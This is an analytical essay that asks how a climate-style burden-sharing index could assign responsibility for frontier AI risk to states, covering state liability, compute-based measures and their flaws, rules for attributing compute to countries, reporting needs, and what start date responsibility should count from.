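Private companies do most frontier training, but the index assigns burdens to states. Caney lists individuals, companies, states and international institutions as four possible polluters. He says that anyone who wants states to pay must explain why the other three do not count. One explanation is that national emissions are the best available estimate of what individuals and companies emit. This explanation is weak for AI because the main developers are few and well known. Another is that companies emit only what their governments permit, which applies to AI with little change.

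Miller (2009) argues in *Global Justice and Climate Change* that it is practical to start with states because they can coordinate individual behaviour on the scale required. States bear the costs first, then have to divide them among their own citizens and companies. A government could collect most of its share of AI costs from its AI companies, which would answer the complaint of a nurse in Ohio who never asked anyone to build a frontier model.

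The most authoritative recent treatment of states' responsibility for polluting companies is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Some governments had argued that a private company's conduct is generally not the conduct of a state. As van Asselt explains, the Court found that a state can be responsible even so, because failing to take the measures needed to limit private emissions under its jurisdiction is the state's own act. By this reasoning, the United States would be responsible for failing to limit the risks from an American company's model, but not as though federal officials had trained the model.

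Van Asselt's account of the opinion and of related rulings suggests four ways in which a state could become responsible for AI risk:

- **Control.** In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that private conduct can count as a state's own if the company exercises powers of the state, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. A laboratory that a defence ministry directs might qualify. A sovereign fund's minority stake probably would not.
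- **Licensing.** The Court named licences for fossil fuel exploration as something that may put a state in breach. Permits for data centres and export licences for chips are the closest equivalents, although a licence with strict safety conditions is evidence of care.
- **Subsidy.** The Court also named fossil fuel subsidies. Governments support AI with tax breaks, public investment and cheap land or power.
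- **Failure to regulate.** States must make rules for private operators, monitor them and enforce the rules. This covers a government that neither owns nor funds the company.

Of the grounds for holding a state responsible for AI risk, failure to regulate applies most widely and is the hardest to deny. The US government showed that it could stop a company's models when it had Anthropic suspend its best ones in June 2026. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) criticises states that keep the benefits of economic growth for themselves while evading accountability for the carbon emitted. Similarly, a government that taxes its AI companies and relies on them for national power has little basis for denying responsibility for the risks.

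More than one state may have had the power to reduce a given AI risk. Arler describes how Apple, Google and Facebook were building server centres in Denmark, which officials expected to use 16 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. The emissions count as Danish, although most of the owners and users live elsewhere. A country that hosts an AI data centre can inspect it and cut off its power, and the country that exports the chips can refuse to sell them. But the developer's home state usually has the most influence over testing, safeguards and release, so it should carry most of the responsibility. This would also stop a company from shifting responsibility to another state by moving a training run there.

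### How far the Court's reasoning reaches

Several parts of the opinion would suit AI. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) says that a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger a state's duty to prevent it, and that both the probability and the severity of the harm matter. The duty applies even though many actors contribute to the problem. States must act with due diligence, meaning reasonable care, and the standard depends heavily on their capabilities. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so it does not depend on finding a particular victim.

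The opinion is not binding, though Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* describes it as highly persuasive, partly because all fifteen judges agreed. It also concerns the environment, and a cyberattack by an AI agent is not environmental damage, so a lawyer would need an older and broader rule. The most likely source is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, where the same Court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The word "knowingly" would matter a great deal, because a government may not know what a model can do until people start using it.

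The Court also treated the reports of the UN's climate panel as the best available science, whereas experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. It could measure states' conduct against the Paris Agreement and other treaties, but no treaty limits the training of frontier AI models. The Court left open how far a state must regulate its companies' activities abroad, which matters when American developers build data centres in other countries.

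Even if the Court's reasoning extended fully to AI, it would not set each state's share of the world's prevention costs. A state that broke its obligations would have to stop, perform its duty and repair any injury. The Court's guiding principles include equity and common but differentiated responsibilities, but not "the polluter pays", which the Court considered separately.

Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, applies the idea of unequal duties to all public goods that involve shared risks, including peace, public health and protection from terrorism. AI safety would fit easily on that list. But Stone notes that industrialised countries expressly denied accepting the principle as customary law, and that unequal duties do not always favour the weak. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital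 ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. An AI treaty could likewise set unequal limits that preserve the lead of the countries that created most of the risk.

### What an index would have to measure

Imposing risk is the ground that best survives the move from carbon to AI. A state would be responsible for the continuing risk that its developers impose on others, to the extent that it could have made them reduce it. For any given year, its responsibility could be written as

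*R* = Σ *c* · *D* · *U* · (1 − *G*)

The sum covers every model that still exists anywhere. *D* is the danger a model would pose if everyone could use it without safeguards, *U* is how widely it is actually used or released, from 0 to 1, and *G* is the fraction of the risk that safeguards remove. *c* is the state's share of control over the developer. Published methods would need their own entry, since they have no users in the ordinary sense.

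In an invented example, two models from different countries each have a danger of 100, and each is under its home state's full control. One stays on its developer's servers, with *U* at 0.5 and *G* at 0.9, and scores 5. The other is free to download, with *U* at 1 and *G* at 0.2, and scores 80, sixteen times as much, though the two may have used the same amount of compute. States are likely to dispute this scoring, because poorer states depend on open models and may not want to discourage their release. Negotiators could lower the charge for open models that bring those states large benefits, which Hansson's test would allow.

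The formula counts all remaining risk, including the risk that careful developers leave. Counting only negligence would work poorly because the index uses shares of a world total, though it might seem fairer, and Caney observes that any polluter-pays rule needs an account of how much people are entitled to pollute. If only one country's developers were negligent in a given year, even slightly, that country would have 100 percent of the world's responsibility and, with equal weights, at least half the burden. If no one were negligent, the shares would be undefined.

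Assigning costs by responsibility will also leave some uncovered, because responsible states may be too poor to pay or may refuse. Caney would pass these costs to the most advantaged, who would also have a duty to build institutions that make refusal harder. This gives capacity a clear role in the index but doesn't justify any particular weight. Page complains that the framework of Baer and colleagues produces definite rankings without explaining why its weights are better than others. For AI, the poor quality of the risk data would at least be a reason to give capacity more weight than responsibility.

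To apply the formula, governments would need tests of dangerous capabilities, records of who uses each model, audits of safeguards, a register of released weights and an agreed rule for dividing control between states. Of the formula's four quantities, outsiders can estimate only *D* today, and only roughly, by counting the compute used in training.

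## Can past frontier compute measure responsibility?

Compute is the only one of these quantities that researchers have estimated for many developers over several years, so an AI version of the index would probably have to start from it. Training compute is a reasonable guide to which models regulators should examine, but a poor basis for dividing burdens, because the index requires a measure of how much more dangerous one model is than another, and compute gives at best a rough ranking of models by danger.

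### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that need oversight. Like Sastry and colleagues, they pointed out that outsiders can check it and that it tends to rise with capability. They added that developers can measure it early in a model's life.

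Frontier compute is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Still, a regulator could cover most American frontier development with the accounts of only a few companies.

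Even supporters of compute thresholds wanted to base few decisions on them. Heim and Koessler warned against using them alone to choose safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argued that capability is an imperfect sign of risk and compute a less direct one, so compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Sara Hooker was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

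These arguments were about thresholds. A threshold works if most dangerous models lie above it, but an index that adds up FLOP is accurate only if twice the compute means twice the responsibility. Suppose danger grows with compute *C* as *C*^α, where nobody has measured α, and two countries have one model each, one trained with ten times as much compute as the other. The country with the larger model has 91 percent of the responsibility if α is 1, 76 percent if α is 0.5, and 64 percent if α is 0.25.

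The race between the United States and China is weak evidence that it is below 1. American developers have several times as much compute, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025 despite the American advantage in compute. The evidence is weak because the most dangerous abilities may appear only in the newest models, in which case a lead of a few months could account for most of the danger at any given time.

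### Where compute and danger diverge

As algorithms improve, measuring responsibility by past compute gives older training runs too much weight. Suppose the compute needed for a particular capability falls by two-thirds every year, so that a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 can be matched by one that takes 10^25 in 2026. The two models are equally dangerous, but the earlier one counts nine times as much.

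An index could correct for this by multiplying each run's compute by 3 for every year since 2024. The correction would depend heavily on an uncertain rate. Over five years, a yearly factor of 3 multiplies a run's compute by 243, while a factor of 2 multiplies it by 32. The correction would also charge latecomers more when they use methods that other developers discovered. That is defensible if states pay for the continuing risk from each model, but harder to defend if they pay for having brought the danger forward.

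Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which improves their abilities. A model that uses 300 billion parameters and writes 10 million tokens of reasoning performs about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of a training run of 10^25 FLOP. National totals of training compute would not include those operations, even if the reasoning found a way into a bank's network.

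Adding all run-time compute to the index would not solve this problem, because most of it does ordinary work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models and about half for research and development. Counting both would roughly double its total, mainly because people ask its models harmless questions. Operations per second are also a poor measure of run-time capacity, which depends on memory and communication between chips too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold.

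Distillation creates a different error, because a developer that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones. The committee was arguing for tougher American policy, and Anthropic, which also wants policymakers to disrupt distillation, competes with the Chinese developers, so the size of the effect is open to doubt.

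Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a distilled copy with similar abilities took 5 × 10^24. The index would count the copy only a twentieth as much as the original, so copying would greatly reduce its developer's measured responsibility. If the index also counted the original's compute toward each copy, ten copies would add 10^27 FLOP to the world total for training that happened once. It would be better to score the copy by testing its abilities. The original developer's country should be held responsible for the copy only if the developer or the government neglected reasonable protections against copying.

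A compute count also leaves out whether a developer releases a model's weights. China's frontier laboratories publish much more than their American rivals, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open models in ways that are hard to track. If open release increases risk, a compute count understates China's responsibility.

How widely people use these models is hard to measure. OpenRouter is a service that connects software developers to many companies' models. In one week of August 2026, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on it and American models 9.17 trillion, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Many customers of American companies, however, buy from them directly rather than through OpenRouter. Epoch AI also finds that China's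 six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The most harmful error would be to count compute spent on safety work towards responsibility. Suppose two developers each spend 80 units of compute on making their models more capable, and one spends another 20 on testing for dangerous abilities and training the model to refuse harmful requests. That developer has used 56 percent of their combined compute, so it would be assigned more responsibility. A company that wanted to reduce its country's share of the burden would be tempted to cut safety work first, because that would cost it the least in sales.

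Exempting safety compute would encourage developers to relabel other training as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and a developer could count all of that compute as safety. The index should instead reduce a developer's share of the burden when independent auditors find that its safeguards work, regardless of how much compute it used on them.

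Even the compute that a developer reports for one model may cover only part of the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours to train its V3 model, or about $5.6 million worth at $2 an hour. The policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out in congressional testimony that these figures covered only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. Epoch AI likewise found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. An index that counted only final runs would encourage developers to describe more of their training as experiments.

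The index should use test results to score a model's danger where such results exist. Compute is most useful for models that nobody tested, including most models from before 2023, because it is often the only evidence left.

### Five ways to assign compute to a country

However the index uses compute, it needs a rule for assigning that compute to countries. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre owned by a Singaporean cloud provider. An American company designed the chips, a Taiwanese company made them, and most of the model's users live in Indonesia. All six countries have some connection to the model.

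Similar cases already exist. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. Negotiators could choose among five rules:

- The developer's home. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the training compute of notable models by the country of the organisation that built them, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all of it. If organisations in several countries built a model together, each country gets an equal part, however little its organisation did.
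- The owner of the chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5 percent.
- The location of the data centre. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate gives the United States 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and China about 10 percent. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5 percent.
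- The maker of the chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 for China's Huawei. "American" here refers to design, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.
- The place of the users. No organisation appears to publish compute by users' country. UNDP's estimate that nearly 70 percent of AI users live in developing countries counts people, not the computing they use.

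Assigning compute to the developer's home country suits the index best in principle, but the data for doing so have deteriorated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. Poleg's method includes only models with a numerical estimate, so a developer that reveals nothing about a training run can remove that run from its country's total and lower the country's measured responsibility.

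Figures for chips are more current, but they cover much more than frontier training. The same Epoch AI article estimates that the five American frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

Chip records also cover only a few years. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* goes back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Estimates of older compute would have to rely on what developers published about individual models.

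### Why estimates of China's share range from 5 to 18 percent

The United States has roughly 70 to 80 percent of AI compute by most measures of ownership or location. Estimates of China's share vary much more in relative terms. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 15 percent, based on a list of known clusters. *Compute Power by Geography*, an unofficial site by Visuals for Humans that uses Epoch AI's data, gives 10.8 percent, based on the 482 of 786 clusters whose location and performance are known.

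| What the estimate measures | China's share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, by computing power, end of 2025 | just over 5 | Epoch AI |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, by electrical power | about 11 | Europe 2031 |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, by computing power | about 10 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips in China, by number of chips | about 18 | 何 |
| Known AI supercomputers in China, March 2025 | about 15 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
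| Known clusters with confirmed locations, to 2025 | 10.8 | Visuals for Humans |

Estimates of China's share of compute vary partly because they use different units. Chinese chips need more electricity for each operation, so China's hardware makes up about 11 percent of the world total in gigawatts but 5 percent in computing power. Counting chips also raises China's share, because China relies more on weaker ones. A treaty that measured compute in gigawatts would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can check a power connection, but it would roughly double China's measured share.

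Computing power is the better unit for responsibility, although it isn't exact either. Epoch AI converts every chip to H100s by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI acknowledges that a chip's real value depends on the task. Huawei's chips may also fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between 5 percent of chips by owner and 10 percent by location, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first takes the diverted chips reported in indictments and the press and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two gives a central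 estimate of 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's compute.

Adding this to the ownership figure raises China's share of world compute to between 8 and 9 percent. This estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI allows for a detection rate from 10 to 80 percent. China's share would be about 7 percent at the low end of Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips, 290,000, and about 13 percent at the high end, 1.6 million.

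The lists of clusters also have gaps, since they include only systems that someone has found, and coverage differs between countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds, because few Chinese systems can be verified and the government reveals little about the country's computing infrastructure. The cluster data and the customs data cover different sets of machines, so the fall from 15 percent in the first to 10 percent in the second doesn't show that China's share shrank by a third.

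The table excludes foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 45 percent of the 20 million sold since 2022. The upper figure is the maximum possible, not a likely value. But even the lower figure, added to owned and smuggled chips, would give Chinese developers about 12 percent of the world's compute, more than twice the share that Chinese companies own.

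These sources of compute may soon shrink. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on the tactics Chinese developers had relied on. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists these tactics as smuggled chips, chips rented just outside China, and distillation. If the measures work, figures for 2025 will overstate the compute Chinese developers can use in 2027, though they will still be right for the models those developers trained in 2025.

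If responsibility has a weight of one half, raising China's share of responsibility from 5 to 15 percent would add 5 percentage points to its share of the burden. In the 2007 climate index, raising the threshold from $6,000 to $12,000 changed China's share by 3.4 points, more than any other setting did. The choice of who counts as a machine's owner could therefore affect China's share more than the threshold did.

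### Charging the users

Some people in the climate debate would attribute the emissions from making goods to the countries that consume them, because consumers benefit from the production. That would reduce China's share of responsibility and increase that of wealthy importers.

Applying the same idea to AI would shift the burden in the opposite direction, because American companies sell AI services to the world. Suppose an American company used 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and 70 percent of the model's users live in developing countries. If the index divided training compute equally among users, those countries would be held responsible for 7 × 10^25 FLOP of a training run they had no say in. Dividing it by what users spend would shift more of the responsibility to rich countries, but a Kenyan clinic's spending on the model would still make Kenya partly responsible for an American company's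 decision.

The analogy also fails technically, because a model's training compute does not grow with use. A factory burns more fuel for each additional shirt, so a person who buys one causes some extra emissions, whereas developers train a model once, however many people use it. Running the model does take more compute for each answer, so users are more closely connected to that compute, but most of their use is too harmless to justify a charge.

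Consumption accounting stops companies from lowering a country's total by moving production abroad, but so does assigning training to the developer's home country. A developer might instead move its legal headquarters, so the rule should define home as the country where managers make decisions about training and release.

### Which rule fits which kind of responsibility

If responsibility means imposing risk on others, the natural choice is still to assign compute to the developer's home country, because the owner of the chips often knows little about what runs on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, yet Epoch AI's ownership data credits it to the cloud companies. The difference matters little for the United States, where both the developers and the cloud companies are based, but it matters a great deal for a Chinese developer that rents from a foreign provider.

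Counting compute by location fits a state's duty to supervise what happens on its territory. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that a machine's location does not show who uses it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes American infrastructure that runs Chinese models, and a count by location would record this as American compute.

Counting compute against the chip maker's country would reflect that country's control over exports. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that only two of the models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. This rule would therefore count nearly all of China's models against the United States, including those trained on chips smuggled there against American law. It would also be hard to decide which country made a chip,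 because the designer, the factory and the supplier of the factory's machines are often in different countries. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers.

If responsibility depended on benefit, the index would have to follow the profits of owners and the gains of users rather than machines.

An index could combine several rules by dividing each run's compute among countries. For example, it might assign 80 percent to the developer's home country and 10 percent each to the countries that hosted the data centre and exported the chips. In the Malaysian example, China would be responsible for 80 percent of the run, and Malaysia and the United States for 10 percent each. The small shares would give host and exporting governments a reason to ask who uses the machines. Chips that were smuggled despite reasonable enforcement should not count against the exporter, whose share would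 pass to the developer's home country.

### What states would have to report

None of this works unless outsiders can check the totals. An auditable index would need at least four kinds of record:

- Developers would report the compute used for every large training run and for research as a whole. They would also name any models whose outputs they trained on, the countries where they did the work, and whether they released the weights.
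- Cloud companies would report how many chip-hours they rented to each large customer and where the customer's parent company is based. This would narrow the enormous range for Chinese use of foreign clouds, a figure that providers do not publish.
- Chip makers and owners would keep a register of chips from sale to disposal, including transfers between owners.
- Data centres would report their electricity use, which inspectors could compare with the reported compute.

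Electricity would provide a useful check on the compute that developers report. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated from this that it had 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If each performed 10^15 operations a second and achieved 30 percent of that in practice, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations in a year. OpenAI's share for research and development is roughly half, which would be 8 × 10^27 operations, about eight times as many as in the largest training runs of early 2026. A developer of that size that reported only one run of 10^27 FLOP would have to explain how it had used the rest of its compute.

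Researchers are also working on ways to verify a chip's location. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, discusses a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of how much such methods can help enforce export controls. These methods could show that a chip registered in Malaysia is now in China, but not whether a chip that stayed in Malaysia was training a model for a company in Beijing, so cloud records would still be necessary.

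China and the United States would each have to let the other check its figures, which neither does now. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, mainly to manage the risks of AI systems that speed up AI research. The same measures could also support an index.

Until they exist, the index could assign a high estimate to any country that withholds its records. For smuggled chips, that would mean attributing 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China instead of 660,000 and letting it present evidence for a lower number. The same rule would apply to American companies that hide their training runs, with estimates based on the most computation their chips could have done.

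## From what date should responsibility for AI risk count?

A total of past compute also needs a starting date. The climate index counts emissions from 1990. Its creators justified that date by excusable ignorance, the claim that people are not to blame for harm or risk they could not reasonably have known they were causing. AI developers could make the same argument about models they trained before the dangers were widely known.

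### Why the climate index starts in 1990

Baer and colleagues attribute the world's early inaction on climate change to simple ignorance, which they call "entirely excusable". They count responsibility from 1990 because the UN's climate panel published its first report that year and made the risks plain to the public. But the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius had identified the potential risk in 1896, some universities taught it in the 1940s, and the Johnson administration studied it in the 1960s. Baer and colleagues think ignorance gradually gave way to denial, which served short-term interests and which some companies encouraged with propaganda.

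Knowledge spread gradually, so any single date is partly a convention. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, notes that the philosopher Axel Gosseries has considered 1840, 1896, 1967, 1990 and 1995. Legal Planet's *Responsibility for Historic Harm* (2018) applies the legal test for negligence, whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, and finds that one could have "by 1990 if not earlier". Beynon (2023), in *Who Should Pay?*, prefers 1979, the year the first World Climate Conference was held and world leaders began to mention the climate noticeably more often at the UN General Assembly. That date is based on what governments knew rather than on what one scientist knew in 1896.

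Carbon dioxide from Victorian factories still warms the planet, so the case for counting from 1850 does not depend on what their owners knew. Liu and Zhang (2024), in *The Start Matters*, argue that counting from 1990 hides which countries grew rich on fossil fuels. Both work for institutions in China, and China would owe less under the earlier date, but the physical point is sound. Beynon replies that a country's ability to pay already reflects the wealth it gained from early industrialisation.

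The physical argument for counting old emissions doesn't apply to old compute, because a model from 2012 that nobody uses adds no risk today. The case for counting old compute has to rest on what developers knew or what they gained.

### Does ignorance excuse anyone from paying?

A person can have a duty to put a bad situation right without having done anything wrong. Butt uses David Miller's term "remedial responsibility" for this duty. Someone who promises to cover a friend's debts has it, for example. The dispute over old emissions is about whether causing harm in ignorance also creates such a duty.

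Under fault liability, people are not responsible for harm they could not have anticipated. Simon Caney wrote in 2010 that it seems "extremely harsh" to charge past emitters for such harm. Wündisch (2017), in *Does excusable ignorance absolve of liability for costs?*, argues that excusable ignorance removes both blame and the duty to pay, except where strict liability has its own justification. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, whatever they knew. The usual argument for this is that somebody has to bear the cost, and the victims were innocent too.

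*Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance* (Bell, 2011) develops a compromise from an idea of Caney's, in which ignorant polluters pay, but only up to the amount they gained. If a company unknowingly caused $10 million of damage and made $3 million from the activity, it would owe $3 million. The company would be no worse off than if it had never started, and the victims would receive some compensation.

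Bell's compromise raises the question of benefits that people keep after they learn the facts. In his 2023 book *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, Gosseries argued that emissions before 1990 should not affect anyone's duties today, since many of the emitters are dead and the rest were ignorant. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, replies with a story about three café owners. Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave gains as many customers because lightning made the tree outside his café unusually beautiful. Clare and Dave are equally innocent, but Duus-Otterstrom thinks Clare has a special reason to give up her gains once she learns where they came from, because Andrew's plan succeeds if she keeps them.

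In his reply, *Past Emissions and Distributive Climate Duties*, Gosseries (2024) objects that Clare's gain was as much beyond her control as Dave's. He doubts that she can owe more unless she is somehow to blame. He was more sympathetic to such duties twenty years earlier, when he argued in *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004) that polluters' descendants could owe compensation as free-riders on their ancestors' acts.

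This dispute is easier to settle for AI, because the companies that trained the early models are mostly the ones that still profit from them. Such a company is closer to Andrew than to Clare, except that it may not have known the rumour was false. Even on Bell's compromise, it would owe something for its early training if that training had left others worse off. Duus-Otterstrom also points out that ignorance is a "fleeting" excuse, since every year more of the record dates from after the warnings. The excuse has already lapsed for AI, though it will take decades to do so for climate change.

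### When ignorance is itself a fault

Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have known better. Butt reports Alexa Zellentin's argument that early industrialists had at least some sign of environmental danger. They could have known that they were starting something they did not fully control and whose effects they could not foresee.

This description fits AI developers fairly well. Before training a model, they cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do, so even a developer who had never read a warning knew that the result was uncertain. But almost all research has unforeseeable effects, so Zellentin's argument would apply too widely if uncertainty alone were enough. There has to be some specific sign of danger, such as an earlier model that unexpectedly wrote working malware.

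Butt gives a different reply. He grants that the emitters' ignorance was innocent, but argues that if they would have carried on even if they had known, their ignorance makes no difference to who should pay. He sets a high standard of proof, similar to "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial.

We have unusually direct evidence of what AI developers do when they know the risks. In 2023 the heads of the leading companies publicly compared the danger to nuclear war, and their companies have since increased the size of their largest training runs about fourfold a year. An earlier warning seems unlikely to have stopped them. But by 2023 they had billions of dollars at stake and rivals close behind. The academics who trained image classifiers in 2012 had neither, and might well have heeded a warning. Butt's argument therefore applies better to the companies of the early 2020s than to the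 laboratories of the early 2010s.

### Who knew what about AI, and when

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines might pursue the goals people gave them in ways those people did not want, and too fast for anyone to intervene. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

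These warnings resemble Arrhenius's. They were correct enough to be worth reading today, but they reached few people and concerned machines nobody knew how to build. A government in 1965 had no frontier developers to regulate, so it could have done little even if it had understood the risk.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a more serious candidate. It set out at length how an AI system could escape human control, and people who ran or funded AI companies read it. From about 2015, the leaders of a frontier laboratory could not plausibly claim ignorance of the argument, though they could still say that other experts rejected it. In 2015, for example, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

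That defence became much weaker in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement showed what the people building the systems believed, but governments had not yet made any commitments.

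In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The signatories included India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and Nigeria. The International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. About a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations. It is the closest equivalent to the climate panel's first report, but it recorded deep disagreement about how likely a loss of control over AI was.

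The Bletchley Declaration is the best starting date for states. If a state is responsible because it failed to limit the risks its developers imposed on others, what matters is what its government knew, and signing the declaration is good evidence that it knew of the risks. A government could object that the declaration contained no scientific findings, and that it was entitled to wait for the report. But a government can know about a risk without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen. For example, a driver who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the brakes will fail already has a reason not to drive.

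### Warnings from the developers themselves

Companies may have known before their governments did. Caney (2024) argues in *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past* that 1990 may be a fair date for the general public but is too late for some oil companies. Historians have found that Total and ExxonMobil understood the problem in the 1970s. In 1965 the president of the American Petroleum Institute quoted the Johnson administration's findings at the industry's annual meeting. Caney concludes that these firms are liable from a much earlier date, even if all their managers from that time are dead, because the firms still exist.

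Evidence that AI developers were aware of the risk is easier to find, since some of them published it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped found OpenAI that December. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because it feared misuse.

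A company cannot claim that a risk was unforeseeable after describing it in public. Some developers reply that they entered the field because of the danger, hoping to make AI safer than less careful rivals would. That may justify what they did, but it also concedes that they knew of the danger. Early warnings don't always prove knowledge, however. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was honest but mistaken, since the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

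Setting an earlier date for every developer that gave a warning would also punish candour. If two laboratories had the same doubts in 2015 and only one published them, the silent one would bear less of the burden, and companies would learn to keep quiet. Tort law avoids this because liability depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, not on what the defendant admitted. Wündisch prefers to base responsibility on what the agent actually knew, which seems fairer to individuals but would strengthen the incentive to stay silent. An AI version of the index should use one date for everyone, based on what a competent developer or government could have known.

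A government that follows Caney could still collect its share of the burden mainly from the companies that have known about the risk longest. Gosseries accepts that courts might hold firms liable for conduct before 1990, without blaming their present managers, because companies that expect such a rule will behave better now.

### Why the date hardly changes the totals

The choice between these dates would be difficult if much depended on it. On raw totals very little does, because frontier compute has grown so quickly. Suppose developers use *C* operations this year and that the amount has grown *g*-fold every year. They used *C*/*g* last year and *C*/*g*² the year before, so the total for all years is

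*C* · (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …) = *C* · *g*/(*g* − 1)

This year's share of all the compute ever used is 1 − 1/*g*, and the share of the last *n* years together is 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ.

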